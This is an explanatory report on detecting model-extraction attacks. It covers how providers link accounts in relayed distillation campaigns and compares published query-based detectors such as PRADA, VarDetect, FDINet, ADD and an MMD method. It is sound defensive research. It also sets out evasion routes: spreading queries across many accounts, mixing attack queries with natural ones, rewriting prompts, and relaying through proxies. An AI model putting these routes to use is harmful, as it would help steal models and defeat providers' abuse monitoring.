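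Some operators overload their accounts. If Zhipu's 3 million exchanges in ten days all went through its 273 accounts, each account averaged about 1,100 a day. Simple volume checks should detect that rate on a consumer plan.

Limits are more useful when accounts are hard to get, because a lower limit forces the attacker to buy more of them. In February, Anthropic tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters had used most. In April it said it would ask some new users for a government ID and a live selfie, according to the identity-management company Okta. No published figures show how much these checks raised the price of an account.

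### Linking accounts step by step

To link accounts, a provider first looks for pairs that have something in common. A service with a million accounts has about 500 billion possible pairs, too many to examine one by one, so the provider lists the accounts that share each payment card, network address or other detail, and compares only accounts on the same list. The September advisory describes groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Virtual cards weaken payment evidence because each account can have its own card number. The leading digits still identify the card's issuer, but thousands of honest customers may use the same issuer.

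The next step is to weight each match. One sensible rule is to estimate how many times more often the match occurs between two accounts of the same operator than between two unrelated accounts, and to give it one point for every factor of ten. Suppose two accounts of the same operator share a given address in 1% of cases. If only 10 of the service's million accounts use that address, the probability that an unrelated account uses it is 0.001%. The match is 1,000 times more likely under common control, so it scores 3 points. If the address belongs to a large university and 10,000 accounts use it, the probability for an unrelated account is also 1%, so the match scores 0. Points from different records can be added only if the records are roughly independent.

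The number of points needed depends on the size of the operation. If one operator runs 24,000 of the million accounts, about one pair in 1,700 belongs to that operator, and a pair needs 3.2 points for it to be as likely as not that the same operator controls both accounts. If the operator runs only 273 accounts, a pair needs about 7 points. Linking accounts in small operations therefore takes much stronger evidence, even though those accounts may be busier.

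To compare timing, the provider can divide the day into 288 five-minute slots and count the slots in which both accounts were active. Two accounts that each use 20 slots at random would share one or two. If both belong to people who work the same eight hours, they would share about four by chance, so a detector that ignores working hours would link many unrelated accounts. A shared count of 12 would be unlikely to occur by chance. Accounts in some pools take turns instead of being active together. SecureWorld reports that StepFun spread its sessions evenly over a pool of employees' accounts. Software that sends each new request to whichever account is free could produce this turn-taking, so regular handovers between accounts also count as evidence.

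Near-duplicate prompts are the most direct link between accounts, and a provider can find them without keeping the text. The provider splits each prompt into overlapping runs of five words, applies a hash function (a fixed rule that converts text to a number) to each run, and keeps only the smallest number. If two prompts have a fraction J of their distinct runs in common, the chance that their smallest numbers match is also J. Repeating this with 128 different hash functions gives an estimate of J that is typically within about 0.04. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word prompt lowers J only to 0.9, but rewriting the whole prompt brings it close to zero. Embeddings can still match a rewritten prompt, but they will also match prompts from unrelated users who ask about the same subject. With either method, the provider has to exclude well-known templates first, because a popular coding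 tool may put the same instructions in front of every user's request.

The provider then draws a graph, with a dot for each account and a line between any two accounts whose points reach a threshold. Accounts joined by lines, directly or through other accounts, form a cluster.

### A worked example with a false link

Suppose a provider is looking for a large pool of accounts and links two accounts if they score at least 4 points. Accounts A to D are a small part of the pool, while E, F and G belong to students taking the same course. The provider gives two accounts 5 points for a shared card, 3 for a shared address, 3 for near-duplicate prompts and 2 for suspicious timing. At first, the score for a shared address is the same however many accounts use it.

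| Pair | What they share | Points at first | Points once the campus address counts for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Payment card | 5 | 5 |
| B and C | Daily handover, near-duplicate prompts | 5 | 5 |
| C and D | Address of a rented server, near-duplicate prompts | 6 | 6 |
| D and E | Campus address, same evening hours | 5 | 2 |
| E and F | Campus address, near-duplicate prompts | 6 | 3 |
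| F and G | Campus address, near-duplicate prompts | 6 | 3 |

The students' prompts match because all three pasted in the same assignment. Some of D's traffic appears to come from the university because its operator sends it through a proxy on a student's laptop. All seven accounts fall into one cluster with the first set of points, but only A to D remain in it with the corrected points.

The provider scores the cluster as it would an account, but compares it with other groups. Each of the four accounts sends 22 requests in its own six-hour shift, so together they are active around the clock. Of the cluster's 88 daily requests, 80 use the same template. Suppose ordinary groups on this service are active for 13 hours a day (standard deviation 4), send 35% of their requests in their most common template (standard deviation 20 points), and send 70 requests a day (standard deviation 40). The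 cluster then scores about 2.8 for hours, 2.8 for repetition and 0.4 for volume, for a total of 6.0. The provider would base its alarm threshold on the total scores of past benign groups.

If the false link had stayed in place and each student had sent ten requests a day, the total would have been 5.6. The score barely changes, so the provider could not tell from it that three students were about to lose their accounts. One precaution is to look for places where a single line connects two halves of a cluster, as the line from D to E did, and to require a second kind of evidence before treating the halves as one.

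### Finding an extractor inside a reseller's pool

Closely linked accounts probably have one operator, but that operator may have nothing to do with extraction. Anthropic's September report describes operators who used Claude to run the personas on a network of fake dating apps, with the aim of defrauding people looking for a date. The network sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, more than 15 times the number of exchanges in DeepSeek's first reported campaign. The operators used throwaway accounts, mostly from Chinese reseller networks, and sent their traffic through a proxy in the United States. Those accounts would have matched on addresses and probably on prompts.

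Resellers make this a common problem. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues that the laboratories extracting models are a small part of the proxy market, and that American writing on distillation wrongly treats the market as something a few laboratories designed for extraction.

Accounts are the wrong unit for analyzing traffic from a reseller's pool, because an account can carry requests from several customers, and each customer's requests can be spread across many accounts. A provider can regroup the requests by shared prompt template, regardless of which account sent them. That would have worked well on Alibaba's fixed prompt, but it would work badly on the customer requests that Moonshot relayed, unless Moonshot's software left an identifying mark on each one.

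Providers have published very little about how they link accounts. Anthropic says it has tools for detecting coordinated activity across many accounts. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company said on October 12 that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation and had made it harder to probe Claude's protected reasoning repeatedly through proxy networks. Anthropic must therefore be linking accounts on a large scale, but outsiders can't tell how many of those links were false.

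### What the provider can't see or can't keep

Many customers reach a model through a cloud platform or an aggregator, a service that offers many companies' models through one account. The intermediary may have the customer's card and address while the model's developer sees neither. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that some aggregators hide user metadata automatically. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies* warns that resellers' mixing of accounts and cloud platforms can make malicious activity hard to detect. A cooperative intermediary could attach a stable pseudonym to each customer's requests, which would let the developer count and compare customers' requests without learning their names. A reseller that breaks the developer's rules has no reason to help, although sub2api tracks every user for billing.

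Network addresses have limits too. The first 10,867 relays Team Cymru found were on 457 networks, and no single company hosted more than about 11% of them, so a provider can't stop them all by blocking one or two hosting companies. Seven of sub2api's 26 commercial sponsors sell residential proxies, and a list of relay servers would miss any relay that uses one.

Privacy limits what a provider can store. The sessions that Chinese companies relayed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. A provider that keeps all prompts for possible extraction investigations also keeps such data. Some business customers' contracts forbid storing their prompts at all. A reasonable compromise would be to keep hashes and daily counts longer than the text. Embeddings need more care, because they preserve much of a prompt's meaning.

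Short retention periods help attackers who wait before switching accounts. If a provider deletes prompts and their hashes after 30 days, it can't match an account that stopped in May with its replacement that started in August, unless the two share a payment card or some other detail it has kept.

Location signals can also flag honest users. Okta reports that Anthropic built a fingerprinting system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, then said it would remove the system because it had other detection methods. A time zone includes far more ordinary customers than resellers, so this kind of signal should carry little weight.

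### Sharing indicators between providers

Some campaigns use several companies' models, so each company sees only part of the operation. Zhipu used another American developer's model to solve cybersecurity exercises and Claude mainly to grade the solutions. Anthropic would have seen grading work, which many customers do, and the other developer would have seen someone practising on security exercises. Together, the two sets of records show answers being collected and checked for quality, which is much closer to evidence of distillation.

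Network addresses are the easiest indicator to share. Team Cymru has given the addresses it identified to the affected providers. However, its count of relays has since grown from 10,867 to over 80,000, so any such list needs constant updating. Hashes from a distinctive prompt may stay useful longer if the companies use the same hash functions and the attacker doesn't rewrite the prompt.

Payment card numbers are harder to protect because hashing doesn't hide them. The first six digits of a 16-digit number identify the issuer and the last is a check digit. That leaves only a billion possibilities per issuer, and a computer can try them all quickly. Companies could add a shared secret to the hash, but every participant would then have to protect it. Registration patterns and client versions reveal less about individuals, but they are weaker evidence that accounts are linked.

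Providers that share indicators also share any mistakes in them. If one provider shares the address of a university or of a home with a hijacked router, others may start suspecting people who have done nothing wrong. If providers recorded why an indicator is suspicious, when it last appeared and how many innocent accounts use it, each recipient could assign its own points to it.

The American government said in April that it planned to share intelligence with AI companies and develop best practices, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). The September advisory asks model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare activity with one another. SecureWorld points out that the advisory doesn't specify who should organise this or what legal protection the companies would need. The companies are competitors, and much of what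 they would share is customer information. For now, they share case by case, as Anthropic did when it told other AI developers how the dating-app operators were using their models.

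## Detectors that test whether a client's queries look natural

Between 2017 and 2025, researchers built detectors for models that classify images or rows in a table. These detectors examine only the inputs, not who sent them, on the theory that someone copying a model sends different inputs from someone using it.

Three kinds of attack query recur in the tests. Some attackers repeatedly alter a few real images slightly to find where the model's answer changes. Others send ordinary photographs from an unrelated collection, and still others send images from a generator network trained for the attack. Nearly all the results date from before 2025 and concern small models, so they show what worked against the attacks of that time.

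### How much of a decision tree a client has covered

A decision tree divides its inputs into regions called leaves and gives the same answer everywhere in a leaf. If the features are numbers, every leaf is a box, so a client who knows that two inputs fall in the same leaf also knows the answer for every input in the box that has them at opposite corners.

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much of a decision tree each client could have learned. For each client and leaf, a monitor stores the lowest and highest values the client has queried for every feature. For example, if a leaf covers the values 0 to 10 on two features and a client has sent the points (2, 3), (8, 5) and (4, 9), the points span 6 units on each feature, so the client has covered 36 of the leaf's 100 square units. For each class, the monitor adds up the covered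 volume, divides it by the class's total volume, and weights the result by how common the class is. The sum across all classes is the client's "extraction status," a percentage, and the model's owner chooses the level that triggers a warning.

Categories such as marital status have no volume, so the researchers also built a version that can handle them. It trains a separate decision tree on each client's queries and answers, then uses information gain to measure how well that tree sorts a validation set into the correct classes. Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty about the class once the tree has sorted the data. If a client's tree achieves 60% of the original model's information gain, the client's extraction status is 60%. This version has to store every query.

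Both versions can assess groups of clients. Checking every possible group would take too long, so the monitor starts with the client who has learned the most and repeatedly adds whichever client contributes the most new knowledge. In one test, ten clients attacked a decision tree trained on survey data, using the branch-by-branch method of Tramèr and colleagues. After 1,000 queries each, the best-informed client had a status of 28%, the best three together had 51%, and the best five had 69%.

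Kesarwani and colleagues simulated only attackers, so they could not report a false positive rate. An honest customer with varied data could cover as much of a tree as an attacker. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) later tested the information-gain method on image classifiers in *FDINET*. They found that it gave benign clients a high extraction status and attackers who used generated images a very low one.

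### How far apart the queries are

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) examines how a client's queries relate to one another instead of what the client has learned. Distances between randomly chosen points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, and the researchers expected distances between an honest client's images to do the same. An attacker who makes altered copies of an image controls the distance between them, which should distort the distribution.

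PRADA performs these steps for each query:

1. Find the class the model assigns to the query, and measure the distance from the query to each stored query of that class. Record the smallest distance, d_min. For images, the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, calculated over the pixels.
2. If d_min is above a threshold for that class, store the query as well. The threshold is the mean minus one standard deviation of the d_min values of the stored queries, and it can only rise. This keeps near-duplicates out of the store.
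3. Once the client has more than 100 recorded distances, drop any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Calculate the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W for the rest.
4. Raise an alarm if W is below a fixed threshold δ.

The statistic is

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean distance, and the aᵢ are published constants that depend on where sorted values from a bell curve would be expected to fall. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve and lower when they don't.

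Suppose a new image, which the model labels a 7, is 6.4, 5.0 and 9.1 units from the three stored 7s. Its d_min is 5.0. The table shows ten such values for an invented customer and ten for an invented attacker. The attacker sent three real images and then seven altered copies, each about one unit from an earlier image.

| Client | Recorded distances, sorted | Numerator | Denominator | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
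| Customer | 3.1, 3.9, 4.2, 4.7, 4.9, 5.0, 5.5, 5.6, 6.4, 6.7 | 10.83 | 11.02 | 0.98 |
| Attacker | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 4.6, 5.2, 6.1 | 25.97 | 39.47 | 0.66 |

With δ at 0.95, only the attacker would set off an alarm. The real detector would not yet have tested either client, because ten distances are too few for a reliable result.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and one of German traffic signs (GTSRB). On digits, with δ set to 0.96, PRADA detected two attacks that used altered images, one after 120 queries and the other after 130, with no false alarms. It took 5,560 queries to detect an older attack, because that attack began with 5,000 random images, which pass this test.

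The attacker had already sent 100 real digits when the alarm went off after 130 queries. The researchers estimated that a copy trained on those digits alone would agree with the original on about 83% of test images, compared with 98% after 102,400 queries. The traffic-sign model was harder to copy. The same attack set off an alarm there after 440 queries, when the copy agreed with the original on about 32% of test images.

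PRADA can raise false alarms on honest use that resembles an attack. The researchers simulated a car that photographs each road sign 30 times as it approaches, which produces runs of similar images. Catching every attack on the traffic-sign model required raising PRADA's detection threshold, δ, to 0.94. At that setting, PRADA wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other benign traffic, counted in blocks of 50 queries, but raised many false alarms on the car's images. With δ at 0.87, it raised no false alarms but never detected one of the four attacks.

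PRADA does badly against attacks such as Knockoff, which query a model with photographs from another collection. Yao and colleagues re-ran PRADA on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Given 500 queries, it detected every attack that used altered images but only 28% of Knockoff attacks. It also flagged 36% of benign clients, a higher rate than for Knockoff, although the researchers had tuned it for few false alarms.

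*D-ADD* (2025) attributes this to PRADA's assumption that a malicious client's queries come from several sources that are far apart, whereas photographs from a single collection have natural distances between them. Yao and colleagues also reported that PRADA detected nothing after 50 queries, but that result isn't very informative because PRADA doesn't run its test until it has 100 distances.

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, looks for the altered copies more directly. Its encoder, a network that turns images into embeddings, is trained to place an image and a slightly altered copy close together. SEAT treats an account as suspicious if it sends too many such pairs. When Yao and colleagues re-ran SEAT on the CIFAR-10 model with 500 queries per client, it detected about 90% of the altered-image attacks and 55% of the Knockoff attacks, with no false alarms. On a model that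 classified faces by gender, it detected none of the Knockoff attacks. With only 50 queries per client, it detected between 0% and 43% of attacks, depending on the attack and the model. These measurements come from a competitor that adapted SEAT's encoder from each target model, so SEAT's designers might have got better results.

### How closely the queries resemble the training data

A provider that trained its own model knows what the model is for, so it can compare incoming queries with the training data. This should catch clients who send photographs from other sources, even if the distances between those photographs look natural.

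*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes VarDetect, which tests whether a client's queries look natural using a variational autoencoder. This is a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, here 32, and learns to rebuild the image from them. Pal and colleagues trained it to give numbers around 0 for the provider's own images and around 5 for copies of those images mixed with random noise. They expected attack queries to fall nearer the noisy copies. Using noisy copies meant they needed no examples of real attacks. They considered this an advantage over the earlier defence in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019), which, according to Pal and colleagues, assumed access to the attacker's dataset.

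VarDetect keeps each client's last 100 queries and compares their compressed forms with those of the training data, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD transforms two sets of data so that their averages also reflect their spread and shape, then measures the distance between those averages. This distance approaches zero for large samples from the same distribution. VarDetect raises an alarm if the MMD exceeds a threshold.

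Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on models for clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. Some benign clients sent images of classes absent from the training data, such as unfamiliar road signs. On all three models, a threshold of 0.5 let every benign client through and caught the attackers who sent random images, altered images or unrelated photographs. On the traffic-sign model, the next lower threshold they tried, 0.25, flagged the clients with unfamiliar signs, and the next higher one, 1.0, missed the attacker who used unrelated photographs. Without attacks to test against, a provider would have had trouble finding that narrow range. The researchers reported only whether each kind of client set off an alarm, so the false positive rate is unknown.

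The paper also reports how accurate the stolen copies were if the provider blocked clients after an alarm. An attacker using unrelated photographs and up to 100,000 queries could make a copy of the traffic-sign model with 94% accuracy when there was no detector, but only 7% when there was one. An attacker who used altered images of clothing still got a copy with 75.5% accuracy, down from 84.7%. Those images are made from real examples of the task, so even the answers received before the block are useful training data. The paper gives the blocking threshold as 0.25 in one place and 0.5 in another, so it's unclear whether this level of protection would also have blocked honest clients with unfamiliar road signs.

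SAME, a 2024 method, also tries to rebuild each image, but it uses the reconstruction error as the score and keeps no history, so spreading queries over many accounts doesn't help an attacker. However, Pal and colleagues had chosen not to judge single queries because honest clients occasionally send strange images too, and the resulting false alarms could overwhelm a security team.

FDINet, from Yao and colleagues, uses the target model's internal features, the lists of numbers that its layers calculate to produce an answer. For each class, the provider picks some typical training images as anchors. When a query arrives, FDINet compares it with every anchor of the predicted class, measuring the distance between the query's features and the anchor's at each of five layers. With 100 anchors, this gives 500 distances. A small classifier uses these distances to decide whether the query looks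 like part of an attack, and FDINet averages the decisions over a batch of the client's queries.

The researchers tested FDINet against six attacks, using general photographs, traffic signs, faces and skin-cancer images. With batches of 50 queries, it detected 80% to 100% of attacks, with a false positive rate of at most 4.1%. With batches of 500, the detection range was the same and there were no false alarms. At a rate of 4.1% per batch, a regular customer who sends 5,000 queries in batches of 50 would set off about four false alarms.

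FDINet's training data is a reason to discount these results somewhat. Its classifier needs examples of suspicious images, and for three of the four models these came from the same collections as the photographs used in two of the attacks. The images themselves were different, but a real provider would rarely know which collection an attacker was going to use.

### FDINet's test for colluding clients

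Yao and colleagues noticed that queries made with the same attack method have similar feature distances, so FDINet uses these distances to look for clients working together. It first excludes clients that look benign, then compares the average distances of each remaining pair with a t-test. The test calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if both clients drew their queries from the same source. If that probability is above 5%, FDINet treats the two clients as colluding.

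This reverses the usual logic of the test, since a high probability means only that the test found no clear difference. Two independent attackers may also be using the same public photographs. In the experiments, FDINet did not reliably distinguish Knockoff from ActiveThief, another attack that drew on the same collection.

The researchers simulated a service with 100 clients, 2 to 20 of whom were colluding, and reported an accuracy above 91%. This figure is hard to interpret. Taken literally, their formula counts only pairs of colluding clients, so the accuracy does not reflect false links between innocent ones. If they meant to count all 4,950 pairs of clients, a detector that never linked anyone would have been more than 96% accurate, because even 20 colluders form only 190 pairs.

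The test also used 50,000 queries from each client. An average account in Alibaba's campaign would have needed nearly two months to send that many, even at the campaign's peak rate.

### A smaller window of queries, in 2025

*Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADD, a detector that needs no training and no examples of attacks. For each class, the provider calculates the average and the spread of the model's internal features over the training images. ADD does the same for a client's most recent queries and compares the two sets of statistics.

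With a single feature, the difference for one class would be

d = (μ_r − μ_a)² + (σ_r − σ_a)²

where μ_r and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation for the training data, and μ_a and σ_a are those for the account. If the training images of cats have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the account's supposed cats have 3.5 and 0.5, then d = 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. The full version uses hundreds of features and also takes account of how they vary together. ADD weights each class by its share of the client's queries. If 12 of 16 queries are supposed cats and the other 4 belong to a class with d = 0.5, the total score is 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.0.

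The table shows the false positive rates of PRADA and ADD when each is set to catch 95% of the malicious traffic. The last column gives the number of recent queries ADD used.

| Model's task | Benign queries | Malicious queries | PRADA | ADD | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | Same source as training data | Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 95.5% | 0.0% | 8 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | Same source as training data | Photographs from CIFAR-10 | 70.2% | 11.1% | 256 |
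| Photographs, 10 classes | Nine of the classes, different source | Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 49.2% | 1.1% | 16 |
| Handwritten digits | All ten digits, different source | Pictures of clothing | 100.0% | 8.0% | 16 |
| Handwritten digits | Only three of the digits, different source | Pictures of clothing | 25.1% | 14.5% | 16 |

ADD did much better than PRADA in all five comparisons and needed very few queries in most of them. The results on digits are less impressive because a person can easily tell clothing from numbers. ADD still flagged 8% of the benign traffic when the digits came from a different source, and 14.5% when the client sent only three of the ten digits. A customer who needs only a narrow part of the task could be wrongly flagged in the same way. The best number of queries also varied from 8 to 256 between tests, and a provider would have to choose one before knowing what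 the attack looked like.

### Natural images that cover too much

Object-detection models, which find and label the objects in a picture, return nothing useful for a picture without familiar objects. An attacker therefore has to send relevant pictures, and detecting the attack requires a different approach. In *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage* (2024), Li, Pu and colleagues assumed that the attacker's images would look normal individually but be unusually varied as a set. Their detector, OSD, uses the idea of coverage that Kesarwani and colleagues had applied to decision trees.

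The provider selects about 20,000 anchor points that represent the range of objects in its training data. OSD measures the share of these points that a client's queries have come close to, and divides it by the number of queries. If the result is too high, OSD starts shifting the boxes it returns around large objects, then checks whether large objects become rarer in the client's later queries. An attacker who uses the copy they are training to choose the next images should select fewer large objects, because the shifted boxes make the copy worse at detecting them. OSD identifies the client as an attacker if the share of large objects after the shift, divided by the share before, is below a set limit. For example, a drop from 30% to 18% gives a ratio of 0.6. This check would probably miss an attacker who had chosen all the images in advance, because the shifted boxes wouldn't affect their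 later queries.

Li and colleagues tested OSD on street scenes, general photographs and aerial images, with four model designs for each. Accuracy ranged from 86% to 100%, and the false positive rate was at most 10%. But each test had only 8 attacks and 20 benign clients, so even zero false positives in a test is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

The accuracy figures also hide some missed attacks. For one model of street scenes, they imply that the coverage check alone caught all 8 attacks and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 benign clients. Adding the second check removed one of those false alarms but missed 2 attacks. For a model of general photographs, the full system missed 3 of 8 attacks. When OSD caught an attacker, the stolen copy was poor, scoring at most 0.092 on a common accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. OSD increased the models' response time by about 10% to 23%.

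The next table compares what a provider needs in order to run the detectors that keep some history.

| Detector | What the provider needs | What it keeps for each client | Queries before an alarm is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree coverage (Kesarwani and colleagues) | Size of each class's region and how common the class is | Lowest and highest feature values per leaf | No fixed minimum |
| PRADA | A distance measure, benign traffic to set δ | Some of the queries, 1 to 30 MB after 6,000 images | Just over 100 |
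| SEAT | A trained encoder | Embeddings of earlier queries | Few alarms at 50 in the re-run |
| VarDetect | Training data, a trained autoencoder | The last 100 queries | 100 |
| FDINet | Training data, internal features, outside images | One batch, or 50,000 queries in the collusion test | 50 |
| ADD | Internal features, averages and spreads from the training data | 64 KB for 64 recent queries | One window, 8 to 256 in the tests |
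| OSD | Training data, part of the model, 20,000 anchors | Coverage record, recent features in compressed form | Depends on how fast coverage grows |

Memory is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At 64 KB per client, one gigabyte holds the data for 16,384 clients. Access to training data can be a bigger problem, since a company that hosts other people's models may not have it.

### When attack queries are ordinary queries

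All these detectors except the coverage methods assume that attack queries are unnatural, either in how they relate to one another or in how little they resemble the training data. Mei and colleagues call this their fundamental assumption and say detection would be impossible without it. They argue that an attacker with plenty of data like the provider's would not need to steal the model.

That argument works only if the attacker's data already has correct labels. A hospital with a million scans but no diagnoses could use someone else's model to label them. Its queries would be exactly what the model was built for, and the only misuse would be training another model on the answers.

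The tests show that the detectors weaken as attack traffic gets closer to normal traffic. FDINet's lowest detection rates with 50 queries, 80% and 82%, came on the CIFAR-10 model, where the attackers' photographs partly overlapped with the training data. VarDetect had the most trouble catching the attack that used unrelated real photographs. Attackers can also make their traffic look more normal by mixing in natural queries, and VarDetect missed those who sent only 5 malicious queries in every 100.

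The assumption that extraction queries look unnatural is even harder to defend for language models. The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed to Claude, for example, came from real users. Measuring how wide a range of topics a client's queries cover might work better, because thousands of customers together ask about many things, but so do the customers of any popular app built on Claude. Yao and colleagues expected FDINet to transfer to language models but left testing this to future work.

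Attackers can evade these detectors by spreading queries over many accounts, even when the queries are unnatural. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts could get around PRADA, and Li and colleagues listed the same weakness for OSD. PRADA and VarDetect each need 100 queries before their first test, which an average account in Moonshot's relay would have taken more than two weeks to send. A provider that had already linked the accounts could have run the test on the whole group within minutes.

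## Detecting extraction in text traffic to language models

A single extraction prompt rarely looks unusual. Liu and colleagues used two existing tools for finding unusual text, DATE and Mahalanobis distance, to score individual queries from published extraction attacks. They measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a random attack query gets a higher score than a random benign one. Guessing would give 50%. DATE reached 49.5% and Mahalanobis distance 70.1%, so a provider that blocked prompts based on either score would also block many prompts from honest customers.

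The two tools work much better on batches of queries than on single queries. When the researchers averaged the scores over windows of 1,500 queries, DATE flagged 99.3% of the windows that contained only attack queries, and Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them.

Liu and colleagues' own detector also evaluates whole windows of traffic and needs no examples of attacks. It tests whether a new window could plausibly be a random sample of the provider's past benign traffic.

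### How the MMD detector works

An encoder first turns every query into an embedding. The detector then compares the window's embeddings with an equally large batch from past benign traffic, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the measure that VarDetect applies to compressed images. MMD relies on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two embeddings. The kernel equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a batch X of m queries and a batch Y of n queries, the estimate is

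MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out i = j. In words, it is the average similarity within X, plus the average similarity within Y, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both batches come from the same source, a query is about as similar to the other batch as to its own, and the result is close to zero.

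This example shows the calculation with single numbers in place of embeddings. Suppose the similarity between x and y is k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), and the two batches are {0, 1} and {2, 3}. The two numbers in each batch are 1 apart, so the similarity within each batch is exp(−0.5) = 0.607. The four pairs between the batches have similarities of 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. MMD² is therefore 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.77.

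Comparing {0, 1} with itself gives about −0.39, although a true squared distance can't be negative. The estimate is negative because the similarities between the batches (1, 0.607, 0.607 and 1) include two exact matches, while the averages within each batch leave out each number's similarity to itself. Leaving it out makes the estimate unbiased, meaning correct on average over many random samples. When the true difference is zero, some estimates have to fall below zero to balance those above it.

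With real embeddings, the kernel also needs a bandwidth, the distance over which similarity fades. Liu and colleagues averaged four kernels, with bandwidths of half, one, two and four times the median distance between benign embeddings.

The threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores from comparing 1,000 pairs of benign batches. Each new window's score was the average of its comparisons with 20 benign reference batches. If the threshold were 0.0004, for example, a window that averaged 0.001 would set off an alarm. The alarm applies to the whole window, so an analyst still has to work out which queries caused it.

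### Results against six other methods

Liu and colleagues built 14 pairs of attack and benign query sets from four published extraction methods. They kept 80% of each pair's benign queries as the reference and used the other 20% to count false alarms. For each pair, they assembled 50 windows of benign traffic, 50 of attack traffic and 50 for each of four mixtures of the two, and repeated everything with three random seeds. They also adapted six other methods to the same windows and set their thresholds from benign traffic too. The table gives the average results in percent.

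| Method | FPR | TPR, 5% attack share | TPR, 10% | TPR, 25% | TPR, 50% | TPR, pure attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| DATE | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 86.1 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
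| CAP | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

PRADA, which tests the distances between queries, did badly even after the adaptation. In its original form it did no better than chance, raising alarms on 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of attack streams. The adapted version sometimes did worse as the attack's share of traffic grew. When Wikipedia sentences were the attack and film-review sentences the benign traffic, it flagged 69% of windows at a 25% attack share, none at 50% and all of them at 100%. The adapted PRADA raises an alarm when its score is unusually high or unusually low, so the score was probably outside the benign range on one side at 25%, within it at 50% and outside it on the other side at 100%.

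Mahalanobis distance is a more serious competitor. It measures how far a query lies from the average benign query, relative to how much benign queries vary in that direction:

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the query's embedding, μ is the average benign embedding, and Σ describes the spread. For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. A window's score is the average over its queries. At a 5% attack share, Mahalanobis distance caught more windows than MMD, but it flagged one benign window in seven.

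Those false alarms were unevenly distributed. On the medical questions, the average FPR over the three seeds was 33.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points. Those figures are possible only if the method flagged no benign windows with two of the seeds and all of them with the third. All 50 benign windows come from the same held-out fifth of the queries, so a slightly unusual fifth can probably push them all over the threshold. The 14.2% average is therefore a poor guide to the false positive rate a provider would see on a given day.

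Averaging distances also hides some changes completely. Suppose benign queries sit at −1, −1, 1 and 1, and a new window has all four queries at 1. The benign mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so every query in both batches has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 and the average does not change. MMD² with the earlier kernel is 0.29, because the new window is missing the half of the usual traffic that sits at −1.

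The table somewhat overstates MMD's advantage over Mahalanobis distance, because the two methods have very different false positive rates. Raising the Mahalanobis threshold to match MMD's false positive rate would also lower the Mahalanobis detection rate, but the averages don't show by how much. Mahalanobis distance was clearly better on three of the four attacks from the MeaeQ method. At a 5% attack share, it caught at least 98.7% of windows with a false positive rate of at most 0.7%, while MMD caught 54.0%, 28.0% and 94.7%.

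### Why the false positive rate was so low

A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of benign comparisons as extraction. MMD's false positive rate was only 0.3%, or six false alarms in 2,100 benign windows. Liu and colleagues don't explain the gap, but one of their side experiments suggests that it may come from comparing each window with several reference batches. The rate was 5.3% with a single reference batch, and 0.3%, 1.1% and 0.3% with 5, 10 and 20 batches.

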